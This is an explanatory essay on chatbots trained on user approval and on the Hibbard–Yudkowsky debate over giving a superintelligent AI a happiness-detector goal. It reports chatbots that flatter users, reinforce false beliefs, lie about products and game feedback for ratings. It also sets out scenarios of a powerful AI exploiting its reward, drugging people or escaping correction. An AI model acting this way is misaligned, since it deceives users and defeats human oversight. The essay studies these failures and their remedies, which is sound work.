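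Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used software to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs or taking over their personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the police were secretly watching them, or script every message to a romantic partner. Interactions with moderate or severe signs of either problem received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

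Ratings fell below average when the conversation showed that the user had followed Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message that "wasn't me". This is partly because the software often identified those cases by expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, because they hadn't recognised any harm to complain about.

The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, which is meant to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, and found that choosing the answers the reward model scored highest made the problem neither much better nor much worse. A broader reward may therefore remove the bias in raw ratings without discouraging the behaviour.

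### Checking results instead of reactions

The simplest remedy is to measure whether the task was done. Cursor tries to do this by counting retained edits, and JD.com by using purchases to train its shopping assistant. In the booking test, the developer could compare the chatbot's claims with the booking records, which would expose every lie.

That comparison would not show that the chatbot had talked people out of booking, because the chatbot would have made no false claim. The developer would also have to count how many people asked for a booking and didn't get one. This corresponds to the last column of the first table, where turning down half the requests cuts the work done properly from 800 to 400. But much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave their partner, has no result that a program can look up.

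### Asking again once the consequences are known

Another remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers trained one version on ratings that simulated shoppers gave right after making a choice. They trained the other on ratings that the shoppers gave after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the shopper discovering that their new television lacked the resolution they needed.

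The version with immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then had 200 people each try one of the two versions. Participants received a requirement to meet, talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

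| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

In the third row, an unsuitable product scores −1, no purchase scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. On average, people who used the first version would have been better off buying nothing. But before learning the outcome, they gave almost the same ratings as the other group, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have known which chatbot was misleading its customers.

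Delayed ratings help because they depend on the product rather than on what the chatbot said about it, so a false promise that wins a sale is unlikely to earn a good rating. They would probably also have exposed the JD.com model's doubtful delivery promise, since the customer would soon have noticed that the parcel was late.

Delaying feedback helps less when people never discover the truth, as with the Claude users who kept their false beliefs. It also makes credit assignment harder, as with the cake that burnt two hours after the recipe. Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by simulating the outcome, but they acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss long chains of consequences. Cursor expects that as its model takes on longer tasks, feedback will come later and less often, but users will be judging finished work.

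### Examining the conversations nobody complained about

A company can also check a random sample of all conversations for mistakes, whether or not the users complained. It can then estimate how many errors people miss or put up with, which it can't learn from complaints. Sharma and colleagues ran this kind of check on about 1.5 million Claude conversations, using software so that no researcher had to read an individual user's messages. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300.

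A company would have to check about 3,900 random conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one example of a problem that rare. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 users has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. It would help to sample separately from groups who may be at greater risk, and to include people who have stopped using the product, in case the system has been driving away those who complain.

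The checker also has to recognise the problem. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, language models could identify open encouragement of harmful urges but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice tests. A transcript seldom shows what the user did next, so even a careful reader will miss some harm.

### Limiting how hard the system pursues approval

Developers can also give people's reactions less weight in the reward. This limits the damage from hacks that nobody has found, although it doesn't detect hacks as the other remedies do. In Meta's experiment, the version with the lower weight lost 4 percent of its helpfulness score instead of 16 percent, and the researchers did not see it repeat its goodbyes.

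This version still had the problem, with about a third of the other version's gain in hearts but more than 60 percent of its increase in answers containing "bye". Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, which would reward an answer for a likely heart only if its helpfulness score was already high. A farewell would then earn that reward when the user was leaving, but not when they had just said hello.

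## Could signs of human happiness serve as a powerful AI's final goal?

Meta's researchers could retrain their chatbot once they noticed its needless farewells, but people might not be able to retrain a machine far more intelligent than they are. Its goal would then have to be right from the start. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a goal based on human faces, voices and gestures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought this goal would be fatal, and the two argued about it for years.

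### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, begins with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as the rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Laws are always ambiguous, and Hibbard worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He preferred to give machines values that would guide their learning, in two steps:

1. Relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
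2. Engineers build the result permanently into more intelligent machines as their reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

Hibbard called this unconditional love for all humans. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat those predictions as rewards. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. In his view, a machine should value each person as a mother values each of her children, concentrate on those who need help, and have no values in its own interest.

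In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard presents prediction as a solution to credit assignment. A chatbot that could simulate the next two hours could connect the wrong oven temperature with the burnt cake before anyone started baking. Hibbard also expects simple machines to recognise happiness with little difficulty, which looks optimistic because people often smile in frustration.

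### The smiley-face objection

Yudkowsky's main objection rests on several premises and would apply even if the machine interpreted every ordinary face correctly. He had a separate objection about drugs.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Many different rules fit the same labelled examples of smiles | Recognition |
| A machine that can reshape the world will reach cases unlike any of the examples | Recognition |
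| In some of those cases, the learned rule will find a smile where people would not | Recognition |
| The machine will follow its rule even if it knows that people meant something else | Motivation |
| By then, people will be unable to correct it | Control |
| Separately, a drug could produce real happiness that people would not want | Whether happiness is the right goal |

Many rules can fit the same labeled examples. An image of four pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of them, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting still agree with every label. Yudkowsky does the same calculation in *Magical Categories* for images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. No realistic set of examples could rule out all but one. Which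 of the remaining rules the learner adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, which may not match what people had in mind.

He illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it classified 100 new photographs perfectly. It then failed the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

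The photographs used to train a smile detector would similarly show people of ordinary size, so they might not teach the detector that size matters. A machine trying to produce as many smiles as possible would then have a strong reason to make them small. One 70-kilogram person contains enough matter for 70 trillion smiling figures weighing a billionth of a gram each. Yudkowsky therefore imagined a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces.

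Testing might not reveal the problem. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it can manufacture smiley faces, it could make trillions of them, which would far outweigh people's frowns.

Even a perfect smile detector would not be enough. Yudkowsky suggests that the machine could wire a person's face into a permanent smile and then make copies. The detector would correctly detect the smile, but a smile is only a sign of happiness.

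In 2003 Yudkowsky argued that giving people a hypothetical drug, "euphoride", would also achieve the goal of Hibbard's machine. If the drug makes people truly happy, even a perfect happiness detector would not prevent this outcome. Anyone who still objects to drugging everyone must want something besides happiness or define happiness more narrowly.

### Hibbard's replies

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email to a discussion list, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine would consider long-term effects. He argued that it would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He added that a baby first loves its mother for simple things like milk and warmth, and later values her in much richer ways. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, he wrote, but had never thought of drugging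 her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This is a reasonable answer to a drug that brings pleasure now and misery later, but it doesn't address a drug that keeps working, or the smiley faces. A machine that predicts its detector's readings a century ahead will still choose a century of tiny smiley faces if they score higher. Hibbard's affection for his wife presumably includes more than pleasure at a sound, so it doesn't show what a machine whose only goal is the detector's output would do.

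The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that criticised the proposal. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email of 5 June, *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a super-intelligent machine could also build a detector more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and it can use many algorithms. Hibbard also saw a contradiction in a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

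Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day, in *Re: Two draft papers*, that the problem affects supervised learning in general. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs of tanks, could have learned the same wrong rule. He pointed out that Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoids this.

In a second reply on 12 June, also titled *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished between telling two images apart and classifying them. A program can tell a smiley face from a photograph by comparing pixels. Whether both should count as smiles depends on what people want, and the pixels don't contain that information.

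Hibbard was right that engineers could train a detector to reject smiley faces by including some in the training data, labelled as non-smiles. But they would have to anticipate every object the machine could easily make that the detector might mistake for a smile, including microscopic dolls and animated masks, because the machine could exploit any one they missed.

### Knowing what people mean

Yudkowsky answered the supposed contradiction by arguing that the machine could know what people meant and still not act on it. In his phrase, "The AI *is* the code." Its goal is not an instruction from someone whose intentions it already wants to fulfil. Suppose the lighting assistant's only goal is to hear as few sighs as possible. It could learn that its owner hates sitting in the dark and use that knowledge to turn off the lights only when the owner is too tired to sigh. Understanding the owner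 better would help it avoid sighs without making it care about the darkness.

This argument covers anything the machine learns after its goal is fixed, but it doesn't refute Hibbard's claim about the detector, because the detector is the goal. If engineers could build in a detector that agreed with people about happiness in every possible case, the machine would be motivated by happiness. Whether they could build such a detector is a question about recognition.

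By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted the detector to stay unchanged. In a design from 2004, one learning process would keep updating the machine's definition of happiness and be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another would learn how to make people happy by the latest definition. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the machine could fill the world with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" to approve its definition.

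Hibbard also suggested rules for combining many people's happiness, including counting the dead as maximally unhappy. Suppose happiness runs from −1 to 1, nine people are at 1 and one is at −0.5. The average is 0.85. Killing the unhappy person would raise the average to 1 if the dead didn't count, but lower it to 0.8 if they counted as −1. Counting the dead this way removes an incentive to kill, but it assumes that the machine already has accurate definitions of a person, death and happiness.

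### Loosemore's defence

Loosemore sided with Hibbard in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He proposed checking code that would compare the machine's plans with what its programmers said they intended. By his account, Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why the machine would not have to check with them before rewiring them. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed that efficiency overrides every other rule, although designers could give it a low priority.

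More broadly, he argued that such a machine would contradict itself. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and its programmers' protests would be strong evidence that it had. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible. He expected that such a machine would either redesign itself or be too irrational to become dangerous. He favoured systems that weigh many weak constraints at once, as he believed human minds do, so that no single instruction could override all the context.

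A commenter on the essay gave the usual reply by asking why a machine programmed to maximise something labelled B001 would switch to B002 after discovering that its programmers would have preferred it. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the view he had criticised.

The commenter's question is still a serious one, because evidence can't prove a goal wrong. If a rational machine predicts that people will enjoy something and they don't, it should correct the prediction. But a goal such as "maximise the detector's output" is neither true nor false, so a machine can pursue it without contradicting itself, even while agreeing that its programmers made a mistake.

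Loosemore's point works better as advice to designers. They could build a machine that treats its goal as an uncertain estimate of what people want, so that protests count as evidence against a plan. They could also require the machine to get people's approval before any action that affects them. The machine would then need to reliably tell free approval from approval it had obtained by pressure or deception, which is another recognition problem.

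### Do modern networks weaken the objection?

*Magical Categories* dates from 2008, when it was much less clear that networks could learn complicated human concepts from examples. For comparison, Yudkowsky asked why nobody simply trained a network to play chess using winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later did something close to this. It learned from games against itself and became better than any human, although it also searched through possible moves. Current language models can explain why a microscopic drawing of a smile is not a happy person.

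People who think this weakens the objection can cite *Magical Categories*, in which Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication". If examples can now convey concepts that he thought they couldn't, that part of his case is weaker. His defenders reply that he always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the difficulty was making it care. His writing supports both readings, since most of the essay is about recognition but his remark that the AI is the code is about motivation.

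A system that recognises ordinary cases well may still be unreliable when a machine searches for whatever scores highest on it. An image generator trained on photographs of faces produces convincing faces because it imitates typical examples. Adjusting pixels to maximise a face detector's score, however, often produces a pattern that no person would call a face. Hibbard's machine would also search for the highest score, but it would do so by changing the world rather than pixels.

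Errors are also easier to correct in chess. When AlphaZero's network overrated a bad position, the program lost games, and training corrected the error. The rules of chess determine the result of every new game, but no such rules determine whether a new kind of creature is happy. People have to judge that, and they can label only what looks happy to them. Wherever they are mistaken, the rule "looks happy to the labeller" fits the training data better than "is happy".

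If a modern network understands happiness well while it is still weak, developers may be able to use that understanding as its goal and correct mistakes before it becomes powerful. The original argument left little room for this possibility. Researchers disagree about whether developers could do this in time and whether the resulting goal would withstand a determined search for loopholes.

### Hibbard's later revisions

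In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged an error in the original article. He traced the idea through later papers to a 2008 version, in which a super-intelligent mind must value the "long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds".

By then he was working on a related problem called *self-delusion*, in which an agent tampers with its own observations to make its reward look high. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first learn a model of the world and then calculate its reward from the model instead of from what it sees:

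$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the record of the agent's actions and observations, $q$ is its learned model, and $z$ is one possible history of the world's hidden states. The agent calculates how good each history would be, $u_q(h,z)$, and weights that value by the history's probability.

In his first example, an agent scores 1 for correctly stating the position of a hidden switch and 0 otherwise. It can work out the position from two other switches that it can see. It can also replace its view of them with anything it likes, but this doesn't raise its score, which depends on the real switch. Replacing the view also loses information, because at each step there is a 1 percent chance that the usual pattern will break. An agent that is 90 percent sure of the position expects a score of 0.9, while one that has replaced its view for long enough expects about 0.5,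 so the agent keeps watching the visible switches.

An agent with this kind of goal would gain nothing by holding a photograph of a smile in front of its camera, because according to its model, its owner's mood would not have changed. Hibbard demonstrates the result through examples and does not give a general proof. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, the agent would eventually have no reason to keep observing.

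For a goal such as "John Smith is healthy", the agent must still find the parts of its model that represent John Smith and his health. Hibbard assumes that it has an algorithm for this. Yudkowsky's recognition premises apply again here, because several parts of the model might fit a description of a happy person. An accurate model also doesn't answer the objection about drugs, since it would show that the drugged owner really is happy.

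Hibbard remained optimistic that machines could learn to recognize what people value. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, he called the institute's view on this too pessimistic, since people are good at learning what those close to them value. Muehlhauser was unsure how much they disagreed, because his side also imagined an early AI that would learn people's values and use them to build its goal.

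The institute later gave Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) its prize for the best safety paper at a conference that year. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he wrote that the paper had been largely forgotten, but its ideas closely resembled those in a new book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He took the agreement as a form of vindication.
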